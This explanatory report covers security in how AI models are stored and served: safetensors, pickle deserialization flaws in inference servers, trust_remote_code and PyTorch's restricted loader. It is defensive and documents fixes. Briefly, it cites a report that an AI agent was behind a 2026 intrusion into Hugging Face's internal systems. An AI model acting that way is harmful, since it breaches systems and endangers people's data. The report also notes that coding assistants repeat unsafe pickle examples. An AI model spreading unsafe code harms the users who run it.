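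### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common way of writing labelled data. It lists every tensor, which is a block of numbers such as one layer of the model, with its number type, its shape and the positions where its data begins and ends. The numbers themselves fill the rest of the file. Here is the header of a tiny invented file with two tensors, `a` and `b`:

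```json
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[16,28]}}
```

`F32` means that each number takes 4 bytes, so the whole file is 148 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112, the length of the header |
| 8–119 | The header text |
| 120–135 | The four numbers of `a` |
| 136–147 | The three numbers of `b` |

The header gives positions relative to its own end, so `b` begins at byte 8 + 112 + 16 = 136. A program that needs only `b` reads the first 120 bytes, jumps to byte 136 and reads 12 more. Pickle is dangerous because loading a file can call functions named in it, which this program never does.

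According to Hugging Face's description of the safetensors library, the header also can't exceed 100 MB, and the blocks of numbers can't overlap or leave gaps, so a small malicious file can't expand to fill the computer's memory. Publishers can add notes to the header, but only as plain text.

Digregorio (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in model-sharing tools, each of which let an attacker run code, and concluded that formats such as JSON are not inherently secure when they carry a whole model object. If a file describes how to rebuild the model's program, the loader has to act on that description, and an attacker can try to make it do something harmful. Safetensors avoids this risk because it has no place for such a description.

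Conversion is also harder because safetensors leaves out some information that PyTorch's pickle-based files keep. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that those files record when two tensors share the same memory. Many language models use one matrix both to represent input words and to predict the next one, and PyTorch stores this matrix once, under two names. According to Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors*, safetensors keeps only one of the names, so a program that looks for the other will report a missing tensor unless the developer uses a special loading function.

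Hugging Face left shared tensors out of safetensors partly because some other libraries, such as TensorFlow, don't support them, and partly because they make it harder to load only part of a file. It acknowledges that they pose no security risk, so some of the trouble in moving to safetensors comes from choices made for convenience rather than safety.

Safe model formats already existed when Hugging Face designed safetensors. Its description of the library rates most of the formats it compares as safe, in a table the author calls personal and probably biased. But those formats had other drawbacks for large models. Protobuf, which ONNX uses, limits files to 2 GB. NumPy's format doesn't support bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI. H5, an older scientific format, depended on about 210,000 lines of code, compared with about 400 for safetensors.

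### Faster and partial loading

Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?*, an early guide for users, reports that reading 500 MB of weights took 3.5 milliseconds with safetensors and 173 milliseconds with pickle, about 50 times as long. Safetensors avoids an extra copy of the data that PyTorch made in memory. But the time to load the complete image-generation model fell only from 2.7 seconds to 2.0, because reading the weights was only part of the work.

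The guide warns that people may notice no difference the first time they use a model, when downloading it or reading it from disk takes most of the time. The gain is largest for people who often switch between models their computer has recently loaded.

Partial loading matters more for very large models, which run on several chips at once. Each chip needs only its own share of the weights, and the header shows where to find it. According to Hugging Face's library description, loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight chips took 10 minutes from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds from safetensors.

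Faster loading probably attracted users to safetensors, but there is little direct evidence for this. Casey and colleagues quote one developer telling another that the format was more about much faster loading than "precaution". Other developers in the study did discuss the danger of pickle. PyTorch (2026), announcing version 2.13, attributes the format's popularity to both fast loading and safety. Finding out which reason mattered more would require a survey of people who switched.

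### The 2023 security audit

Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week in March 2023 auditing the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The review could be this short partly because the library had so little code. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none rated high severity.

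The problem the auditors stressed most was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that one program would load a harmless model and another a malicious one from the same file. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive and contains four such files. Hugging Face then changed the library to reject extra data.

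Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth was that files could include empty tensors, which contain no numbers. Hugging Face banned these but had to allow them again, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

The auditors also recommended that Hugging Face replace JSON, because programs interpret unusual JSON differently, and add an identifying mark and a version number to the file before more people adopted the format. Safetensors still uses JSON and begins with the length of the header, not an identifying mark. Changing either now would produce files that existing programs can't read. A builder should therefore have a new format audited before release, when nobody has files in it.

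The audit allowed Hugging Face to make two changes to Transformers, its library for loading and running models. According to EleutherAI's announcement, Transformers would now install safetensors automatically and, a few months later, start saving new models in that format. The delay would give users time to install software that could read the new files.

### What the converter does, and how often owners accept it

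Making safetensors the default for new models doesn't convert the files of old ones. For these, Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the converter, which sends the owner a converted file as a proposal. Other users can load that file directly from the open proposal without waiting for the owner's answer.

The converter also checks the files it produces. In a version that Hugging Face has published, it stops if the new file is more than 1% larger than the old one, or if any tensor differs from the original. For models that use Transformers, it also loads the model from both files, runs each on the same short input and compares the outputs.

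In August 2024, Casey and colleagues first selected 1,032 repositories that predated the release of safetensors, contained a model file and had changed that year. They found 418 commits (recorded changes) that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these merged one of the converter's proposals. Owners of old models who switched therefore almost always accepted a file that the converter had already made. But at most 418 of the 1,032 repositories, or 41%, had gained a safetensors file in almost two years.

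Even 41% may be too high for old repositories in general. Accepting a proposal counts as a change, so a model dormant for years would enter the sample if its owner accepted a proposal in 2024. The conversions were also unevenly spread over time, with 131 on 27 March 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had just released a new version of the converter, but found no firm evidence. If one organisation converted all its models that day, a single decision would account for about a third of the converter's successes in the sample.

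The researchers then collected the converter's proposals from 35,094 repositories of any age. Owners had merged 13.9% of the proposals and left 83.5% open. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners merged 93% of the proposals made by Hugging Face staff, perhaps because the staff knew the format well and could ask a colleague to accept the file.

These results are consistent with the 95.7% from the older repositories. Few owners converted old models without the converter, and most who received a proposal did nothing with it. Even 13.9% is useful, because it amounts to several thousand models and each proposal requires very little from Hugging Face.

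### Why owners hesitated, and why they kept the old files

To find out why owners didn't merge the proposals, Casey and colleagues read the 27, out of more than 43,000, that had at least two comments from people. In these discussions, owners mostly wanted to check that the converted file worked before they accepted it. Some reported that the file was corrupt and crashed on loading, that the model performed worse, or that it behaved like the ordinary model instead of their refined version. Others asked what safetensors was for.

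People who commented had at least noticed the proposal and thought about it. Many of the owners who never replied may not have seen it, so we can learn little about them from the 27 discussions.

Casey and colleagues are concerned that safetensors may sometimes damage a model's weights. This is unlikely because the converter checks the weights and should stop if a single number differs. A loading mistake, such as looking for a shared tensor under a name that was dropped, seems a more likely cause. In one of the discussions, developers mentioned shared tensors as a reason to check converted models carefully. But the study didn't test the affected models, so the cause is unknown.

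In the older sample, 98.7% of the repositories that had used the converter still contained the old PyTorch file. The converter only adds a file, so owners have to delete the old one themselves. If they don't, some programs may still load the unsafe pickle file.

Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete the old file for consistency as well as security. An owner who improves the model might forget to update one of the files. Two people who download the same model would then get different results, depending on which file their software loads.

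### The security flaw in the conversion service

A malicious pickle file is dangerous to load, and the service has to load a file to convert it. Hugging Face's early guide reassured users that a malicious file would cause trouble for Hugging Face, not for their own computers.

In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that this reassurance was wrong. An attacker could have used a malicious model to take control of the service during conversion, then proposed changes to any repository in the name of Hugging Face's official account or tampered with other people's models as the service converted them. HiddenLayer stopped once it had confirmed the flaw, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had already exploited it.

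Dahlgren and colleagues had found the underlying weakness the year before. They recommended adding a warning in the short term, and either using PyTorch's restricted loader or removing the conversion script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, and the auditors recorded the problem as resolved. The warning could help someone who ran the script on their own computer, but it couldn't protect a service that loaded strangers' files automatically.

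The flaw cast doubt on conversions that owners had already accepted. Microsoft and Google had accepted proposals from the service, including one for a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer advised owners to check their models for tampering. This takes a lot of work, because a person can't tell whether someone has altered a model by reading its numbers.

Nobody has measured how many model owners stopped trusting the converter. Owners accepted a larger share of its proposals in 2024 than in 2023, so trust doesn't seem to have collapsed. However, the yearly figures combine proposals from before and after the disclosure, and a few owners with many models could have raised the acceptance rate.

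### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still run the project day to day, but outsiders have a documented way to join them. Existing files and programs continue to work. Companies that didn't want to depend on a format owned by Hugging Face now have less reason to avoid safetensors, though it had already spread widely under a single owner.

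Hugging Face also announced that it was working with the PyTorch team to use safetensors inside PyTorch. So far, PyTorch has done this only for loading. Since version 2.13, released in July 2026, its standard loading function has been able to open safetensors files without a separate library. PyTorch labels the feature unstable, so its details may still change. An engineer at Meta wrote it, and the release announcement doesn't mention the transfer, so PyTorch might have added it anyway.

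PyTorch still saves with pickle by default, according to its documentation, so a developer who saves a model in the standard way creates another pickle file. PyTorch can't simply replace pickle, because people also use the saving function for Python objects that safetensors can't hold. According to the Linux Foundation, the maintainers aim to have a safe format "everywhere by default". That will require PyTorch either to change what its saving function accepts or to treat models differently from other objects.

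### What a builder should copy

A new format should offer at least one clear gain to people who don't care about the security risk, and its builder should measure that gain on a complete task. A user who expects loading to be 50 times faster may be disappointed to wait 2.0 seconds instead of 2.7. The BLOOM figures, by contrast, measure a wait that developers experienced. The safetensors maintainers are still adding such gains, and their plans include loading models directly onto AI chips and supporting more compact number formats.

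The builder should also supply a converter that gives owners a finished file, along with evidence that the model hasn't changed. Hugging Face's published code compares the old and new models but doesn't report the results in the proposal, which has only a title. Listing the tensors compared and the outputs of both versions in each proposal could spare owners some of the testing they now do themselves.

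Each conversion should run on its own temporary machine that holds no passwords or access keys. A separate program that never loads the old file can then check the new file and send the proposal. If an attacker uses a malicious model to take over the temporary machine, they still can't write to other people's repositories or affect the next conversion.

Finally, the builder needs a plan for deleting the old files. For example, an owner who accepts a converted model in January could announce that they will delete the pickle file in July, and check Hugging Face's request log for remaining downloads in the meantime. After July, the current version of the repository would contain only safetensors, but anyone with an old program could still request the earlier version at their own risk. The converter could prepare the deletion as a second proposal, so the owner would only have to accept it.

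## How to keep unsafe patterns out of new code: memory-safe languages and AI servers

A converter handles existing files but doesn't stop anyone from making new unsafe ones. To reduce memory errors in Android, Google began moving new development to memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin around 2019. It left most of the old C and C++ code alone except to fix bugs. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws to 24% over six years.

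The makers of AI servers had no such policy. Since 2024, security researchers have found the same dangerous use of pickle in one server after another, in code written long after the first warnings about pickle.

### Why most flaws are in new code

Programmers introduce flaws when they write or change code, and each flaw stays until somebody finds and fixes it. If people find about the same fraction of the remaining flaws every year, the number left falls exponentially. Ten-year-old code has therefore lost most of its flaws, while last month's code still has nearly all of them. Google saw this pattern in Android and cites a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues that found the same in open-source software generally.

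For five-year-old code, Google (2024) gives a density of flaws between 3.4 and 7.4 times lower than for new code. The first figure uses flaw lifetimes from the open-source study, and the second uses lifetimes from Android and Google's Chromium browser. From these we can work out a half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining flaws to disappear. If the half-life is h years, the density falls by a factor of 2^(5/h) in five years. Solving for h gives:

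5 / log₂(3.4) ≈ 2.8 years

5 / log₂(7.4) ≈ 1.7 years

Suppose a company has written the same amount of C++ every year for decades, and its code now contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each year people find as many flaws as new code adds, so the total stays the same. With the longer half-life of 2.8 years, only about 90 of the 1,000 are in code more than ten years old, even though most of the company's code may be that old. The table compares four options for the company, assuming that Rust code adds no memory flaws.

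| Invented case | Flaws right away | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep writing only C++ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite all code over ten years old once, then keep writing C++ | 910 | 970 | 990 |
| Write half of all new code in Rust | 1,000 | 650 | 540 |
| Write all new code in Rust | 1,000 | 290 | 90 |

Rewriting the oldest code takes the most work and helps the least, because people would have found most of its flaws anyway and new C++ keeps adding others. This is why Google could leave so much C++ in place. AI tools still struggle to translate large C programs into safe Rust, but for the same reason, this matters less than one might expect.

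Google ran a more realistic simulation, in which the code doubles every six years and the move to memory-safe languages takes ten years. The number of memory flaws fell sharply by the end, although the amount of C++ code was still growing.

The half-life is an average, and it depends on how hard people look for flaws. Old code that nobody examines can keep its flaws for decades. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally harmful, so it can't show which old code is worth replacing. Google does replace some old code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) mentions that Chromium now uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON and web fonts, all of which can come from a malicious website.

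New Rust code also has to work with the old C++ around it. Google paid for tools that let code in the two languages call each other, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose. Without such tools, a programmer who wanted to add a small feature in Rust might first have to rewrite all the C++ code it interacts with.

### Android's results up to 2025

Memory errors fell below 20% of Android's flaws for the first time in 2025. Google reports that their number fell as well as their share. It had counted 27 memory flaws by September 2024 and expected 36 for the whole year. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at the time. For other kinds of flaws to have brought the share from 76% to 24% by themselves, people would have had to find ten times as many of them.

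Google was still writing C++ in 2025. In the first nine months of that year, its own programmers added only slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted lines. Google strongly preferred safe languages but did not ban the others, and this policy still reduced the number of flaws.

Rust also seems to have sped up development. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. The team rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

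Google didn't assign the languages at random, so these figures may overstate the benefit. C++ changes probably involve old, complicated parts of Android more often, and those are hard to change in any language. Even so, programmers who find Rust quicker to work with have a reason to choose it even if they don't care about security, much as faster loading gave people a reason to use safetensors.

### Doubts about the Android evidence

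The number of flaws found in a year depends partly on how much code people wrote and how many researchers were looking. In 2023 the number of memory flaws in Android rose slightly, though their share kept falling. Google attributes the rise to an unusually high number of reports that year. It also acknowledges that its work to make the old C++ code safer may have contributed to the long-term decline, so Rust may not account for all of it.

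Comparing flaws per line of code accounts for changes in the amount of code. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a reliable rate, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if four more flaws turned up, the rate would be 1 per million lines, about a thousand times lower than for C and C++.

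The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading images, in code marked `unsafe`. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way, mainly because an operating system has to deal with hardware and old C code. The flaw let the program write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory, surrounds large blocks with areas that programs can't access, so the program crashed instead of overwriting anything. Google fixed the flaw before any public release and is now adding lessons on `unsafe` code to its Rust course.

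Rust's standard libraries contain `unsafe` code, and almost every Rust program depends on them. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that a Microsoft team using AI tools found memory flaws in these libraries, some of which could affect programs whose programmers had never written `unsafe`. Rust's safety guarantee therefore depends on the library code being correct. But a fix to a shared library helps every program that installs the update, whereas C programmers can make the same mistake separately in thousands of places.

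Google is also unusually rich and controls most decisions about Android. A smaller company can use the same free tools and training material, but it would still have to teach its programmers Rust, and they may be slower at first. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust changes became much faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience.

Even Google can't set the rules for everyone who writes code for Android phones. In November 2026, the chip maker MediaTek described critical flaws in its modem software as out-of-bounds writes, which memory-safe languages prevent. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that one of the critical flaws in Google's own bulletin that month was also a possible out-of-bounds write, in a C++ file. That flaw affects Android 14 to 17, but Google's records don't show whether it also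 affects older versions, so we can't tell whether the code was old or new.

Google does not seem to have published a memory-safety share for 2026 yet. The monthly bulletins are a poor substitute because they count flaws of all kinds and their totals vary widely, from 25 in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) to 216 in November. A full year's figures would be especially useful now that AI tools can search code for flaws. If these tools make old C++ much easier to search, the number of flaws found there could rise for a while even though programmers are adding fewer. That would be good for users in the end, but at first it would look as if Android's approach had stopped working.

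### How pickle spread between AI servers

An AI inference server is a program that runs a trained model and answers users' requests. A large model needs several processes, often on several machines, which constantly send each other messages. Many servers use a free library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version offers a choice of functions for receiving a message:

```python
task = socket.recv_pyobj()   # receives a message and unpickles it
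task = socket.recv_json()    # receives a message and reads it as plain data
```

The first function is convenient because the sender can pass almost any Python object. But it loads the message with pickle, so a message can run commands just as a malicious model file can. The danger is small if only the server's own processes can reach the socket, the point where it receives messages. In the servers that Oligo Security examined, the sockets accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so an attacker who could reach one could run commands without tricking anybody into downloading a file.

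Oligo Security first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. By November 2025 it had reported nearly identical code in several of the most widely used servers, with mixed results:

| Server | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
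| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Had not fixed it |

NVIDIA's check blocks people who don't have the key, but anyone who steals it can probably still run commands. Meta and Modular removed that risk by no longer using pickle for these messages.

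The code was so similar partly because developers had copied it. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. The evidence of copying is weaker for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

Oligo Security attributes the copying to circumstances rather than carelessness. Teams in this field compete on speed and routinely borrow each other's code, and the documentation for functions like `recv_pyobj()` rarely warns about the danger. Coding assistants such as ChatGPT also tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the developers who issued fixes evidently agreed that the flaws were real.

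It is less clear how many servers attackers could have taken over. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working AI servers, but it doesn't report how many of them used pickle. Attackers do target AI companies. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that an intruder gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal databases and credentials in July 2026.

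### The same mistake in 2026

SGLang's developers had known about the problem since at least 2025. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, announced three more unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang. Two were in parts of the server that loaded messages from the network without checking the sender. The third was in a script for replaying crash records, and an attacker would have to plant a malicious file to exploit it. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

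One of the network flaws was in SGLang's module for generating images and other media. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists only versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as vulnerable. This suggests that the flaw arrived with new code and wasn't simply left over from what SGLang had copied from vLLM.

Two months later, on 18 May, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). The same module had another socket that loaded pickle messages and by default accepted connections from any network the machine was on. An optional feature also used dill, an extension of pickle with the same weakness. CERT/CC had contacted the project on 2 April, but at publication it had received no answer and there was no fix.

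Hugging Face created safetensors because pickle is dangerous, but used pickle in its own robotics software, LeRobot. A robot running LeRobot can send its camera images and other observations to a more powerful computer, which runs the model and sends back movements. Both machines used pickle to read these messages, which were unencrypted, and neither checked who had sent them. An attacker on the network could therefore take over either machine, according to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD.

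A researcher reported this to the LeRobot team in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). The team agreed in January that the code was unsafe and needed an almost complete rewrite. Its technical lead said security hadn't been a priority because LeRobot had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes. A second researcher, Valentin Lobstein, found the flaw independently and published the details in April. The team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July (Hugging Face, *LeRobot v0.6.0*, 2026), more than six months after the first report.

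Lobstein also noticed that the lines with pickle carried the comment `# nosec`, which makes a security scanner ignore them. The programmers had presumably seen a warning, or expected one, and they turned it off. Better scanning would not have helped LeRobot unless somebody else had to approve the exception.

A similar flaw turned up in October 2026 in LMCache, which speeds up AI servers by storing and reusing earlier calculations. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that every version from 0.3.9 until the fix in 0.5.6 loaded messages between processes unsafely, which could let an attacker run code without a password.

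These reports show that the pattern keeps returning, but they don't show how common it is, because researchers now know to look for it and nobody has counted the new servers that avoid it.

### Code that comes with a model

A model can be dangerous to load even if its repository contains no pickle files. A safetensors file doesn't include the code that defines the model's architecture. For most models, that code is already in Hugging Face's Transformers library, but the publisher of an unusual model can put it in the repository as Python files. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads and runs these files, which can do anything the user could do on that computer.

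*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. Adding four smaller sites brings the number to about 46,000, though one of them copies repositories from elsewhere, so the researchers may have counted some twice. On Hugging Face, publishers created fewer than 100 of these repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released major new models. People who adapt a popular model usually publish their version in a new repository, which can include any unsafe code from the original.

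The researchers also ran security scanners on the files that loading a model could reach. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, mostly for minor weaknesses. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe ways of loading data, such as pickle. A search for known malware turned up mainly harmless matches, for example with the signature of a 3D file format, so the study found little sign of attacks. The main concern is how many models rely on users trusting a stranger's code, since an attacker can change a harmless file later.

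None of the five sites isolated the code from the rest of the user's computer, and many users didn't understand what they were agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions and found that some developers thought the setting only allowed Transformers to load descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a specific version of the model, a separate precaution that stops the publisher from changing the code after the user has checked it.

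Some developers in the discussions had the better idea of asking Hugging Face to add a model's code to Transformers itself. Then the library's maintainers can review the code once, and users can leave the setting off. This takes the maintainers more time than a warning does, but it spares users a choice they are badly placed to make.

### What Android had that the AI servers lacked

The difficulty of switching can't explain why Android did better. Replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack in a server's messages is a small job compared with teaching hundreds of programmers Rust, and Modular did it quickly. The danger of pickle was also public knowledge.

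A more likely explanation is that Google set a policy for all new Android code, while the AI projects mostly repaired the lines that researchers had reported. Those repairs don't affect how programmers write new code. SGLang's developers fixed one unsafe socket in the media module, but the same module had another.

An AI project could adopt Android's approach in an afternoon. It would start by listing every place where its code already loads data unsafely, for example with this command:

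```
grep -rnE "(pickle|dill)\.loads?\(|recv_pyobj\(" src/
```

The project's automatic tests would then reject any change that adds a forbidden call in a place not on the list. Nobody has to rewrite the old code first, and the list of allowed places can only get shorter. The search includes `recv_pyobj` because that function calls pickle inside ZeroMQ, so searching only the project's own code for the word "pickle" would miss it. Python has many other ways to load an object, so the set of forbidden functions will need to grow as people find them.

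Some exceptions will be necessary, as they are in Rust. At Google, reviewers give extra attention to Rust code marked `unsafe`. LeRobot's `# nosec` comment was a similar marker, but it silenced Bandit's warning without prompting a review. A project can require a second person to approve each new exception, and can periodically run Bandit with `--ignore-nosec` to see the suppressed warnings. These checks matter more as AI tools write a growing share of new code, because the tools can add unsafe lines faster than people can read them.

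Programmers also need a safe example that is as easy to copy as the unsafe one. SGLang and Modular took code from vLLM because it worked and ran fast, and they would probably have copied a safe version just as readily. Someone who wants to remove a pattern from a whole field should therefore start with the projects that others copy from. They will then have to contact the copying projects one by one, because fixing the original doesn't change the copies.

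## How to change a default that breaks old code: PyTorch and Transformers

The developers of a library can change its default behavior without persuading each project that uses it. Every program that leaves the setting alone changes when it next updates the library. Research on defaults suggests that this can be very effective, but most of it concerns choices where people can accept the default and notice nothing, while a safer software default can stop a working program from running.

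### How strongly people follow defaults

A default can change what people have formally agreed to much more than it changes the outcome. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out. In Germany, where donors had to sign up, 12% of people had consented, compared with 99.98% in Austria, where the law presumes consent. But actual donations were only about 16% higher under presumed consent, because families and hospitals also affect whether a donation takes place.

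*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 75%. Effects varied widely between studies and were larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the way things already were.

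A software default that breaks old code is still a recommendation, but it goes against the status quo because the user's program worked before the change. Under an opt-out system, someone who does nothing remains an organ donor, but a user whose program has stopped has to fix it, and opting out of the new default may be the quickest way. The research on defaults should still apply to users whose files load as before, since they may never notice the change.

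### Four stages

Maintainers can introduce a safer option in four stages, so that fewer people meet the breaking change unprepared.

In the first stage, the safer option is opt-in. Few people use it, but they find bugs before it affects anyone else. In the second stage, the program loads the safer file when there is one and the old kind otherwise. This breaks very little, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can publish a model with only a pickle file. In the third stage, the safer option becomes the default, but users can opt out. In the fourth, the maintainers remove the unsafe option.

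| Stage | Loading files with PyTorch | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Version 1.13, late 2022 | Saving as safetensors on request |
| Preferred when present | Not used | Loads safetensors files first if the safetensors library is installed; always installed from May 2023 |
| Default with an opt-out | Version 2.6, January 2025 | Saves as safetensors from November 2023 |
| Unsafe path removed | Not yet | Saving choice removed in version 5, January 2026 |

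PyTorch restricted loading, which affects all existing files. Transformers could go further without making old models unusable because it mainly changed saving, which affects only new files.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

Programmers set `weights_only=True` to turn on the restricted loader, which uses a list of approved functions and classes. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the first version of this list covered plain values such as numbers and text, simple containers such as lists, and PyTorch's own tensor types.

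Haystack's developers, who maintain a library for building search systems, wanted to apply the restriction to every model they loaded. They hit what looked like a bug in PyTorch 1.13 and decided to wait for the next release. If the restriction had already been the default, every PyTorch user could have run into the same problem.

PyTorch began warning users of the coming change in July 2024, with version 2.4. PyTorch (2025) announced the new default with version 2.6 on 29 January 2025, calling it an important security improvement that would break compatibility. Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, perhaps because PyTorch's daily test builds already had the new default by then.

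One of PyTorch's developers had explained the reasons in a forum post, mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*. The post mentions an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had attacked training on a large computer cluster by hiding code in saved models. It also lists what would stop working, which depends mostly on how the author had saved the file:

```python
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "weights.pt")   # named blocks of numbers: still loads
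torch.save(model, "model.pt")                  # the whole Python object: now fails
```

PyTorch had long recommended the first method, so people who followed its advice had little to fix. Files with NumPy arrays (blocks of numbers from a widely used Python mathematics library) or custom tensor types would load only after the user approved those types.

Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader rejects. These repositories accounted for 79.6 million downloads in a month, about a fifth of all downloads of pickle-only repositories. Counting repositories alone therefore somewhat understates how many users the change affects.

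Only 36 functions and classes caused all these failures, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. PyTorch could have prevented some of the failures by adding the harmless functions and classes to its approved list before the change. Someone would have to check each one carefully, because an attacker can call an approved function with any data.

A failure rate of 15.4% may sound tolerable, but most people who use many models will run into it. Suppose someone tries ten of these repositories, chosen at random. The chance that at least one contains a model that won't load is:

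1 − (1 − 0.154)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

If this person responds by turning the restriction off everywhere, they lose its protection for the other models too.

### The one-line repair

A user whose file no longer loads can either turn the restriction off or approve only what the file needs. Here `Scaler` stands for a class that the restricted loader doesn't know:

```python
torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=False)         # allows every function

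with torch.serialization.safe_globals([Scaler]):   # also allows this class
    torch.load("model.pt")
```

Flair's developers used the first repair inside their library. A bug report about FastSAM, a model that finds objects in images, proposed the same line for both places where the Ultralytics function `torch_safe_load` loads model files. The reporter argued that the file that failed came from the official model. That may have been true, but the change would also turn off the restriction for any file from a stranger that the function loads.

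PyTorch's error message makes people more likely to choose the full opt-out. It lists that option before the narrow exception, with a note that the opt-out "will likely succeed" but should be used only for files from a trusted source. PyTorch also recommends the full opt-out for old files that contain a whole model.

Adding the narrow exception can also take several attempts. PyTorch offers a function that lists the names a file needs, but it misses some that appear only during loading, such as NumPy's data types. The user then gets a second error, and the name they have to approve differs before and after NumPy 1.25. A user with a deadline will probably set `weights_only=False` instead.

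Two environment variables, which are set outside a program's code, can override the default for the whole program. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` restores the old behaviour wherever the code doesn't set `weights_only` itself. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` applies the restriction everywhere, even where a library has switched it off. Setting the second variable on a company's machines would stop Flair's models from loading, but it would also show the company which of its programs depend on a hidden opt-out.

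Transformers used the narrow exception. Its Trainer tool loads a saved file containing some NumPy objects when a user resumes an interrupted training run. *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6*, an update to Transformers by Intel engineer Rogozhkin, approved those objects for that step only.

However, the Trainer relied on PyTorch's default instead of setting `weights_only=True`. In PyTorch versions before 2.6, that default was unrestricted, so approving a few objects didn't protect users of those versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, warns that a malicious file could therefore run code when someone resumed training. A library that supports both old and new versions of PyTorch should set the safe value explicitly.

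Software could also write the narrow exception for the user. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, reads a library's source code, works out which functions its models need, and allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the running time. The best existing loader accepted 22% fewer of the harmless models. An attacker would be limited to the functions PickleBall allows, but might still misuse them.

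When PyTorch later changed the default for `torch.hub`, a tool that downloads models together with their code, it gave users an easier way to make exceptions. `torch.hub` used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only a warning. Since version 2.11, released in March 2026, it has asked the user to confirm first (PyTorch release notes, *pypi torch 2.11.0*). Typing "yes" for one repository takes less effort than changing the program to trust every repository. The prompt works less well for unattended programs, because nobody is there to answer.

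### Flaws in the restricted loader

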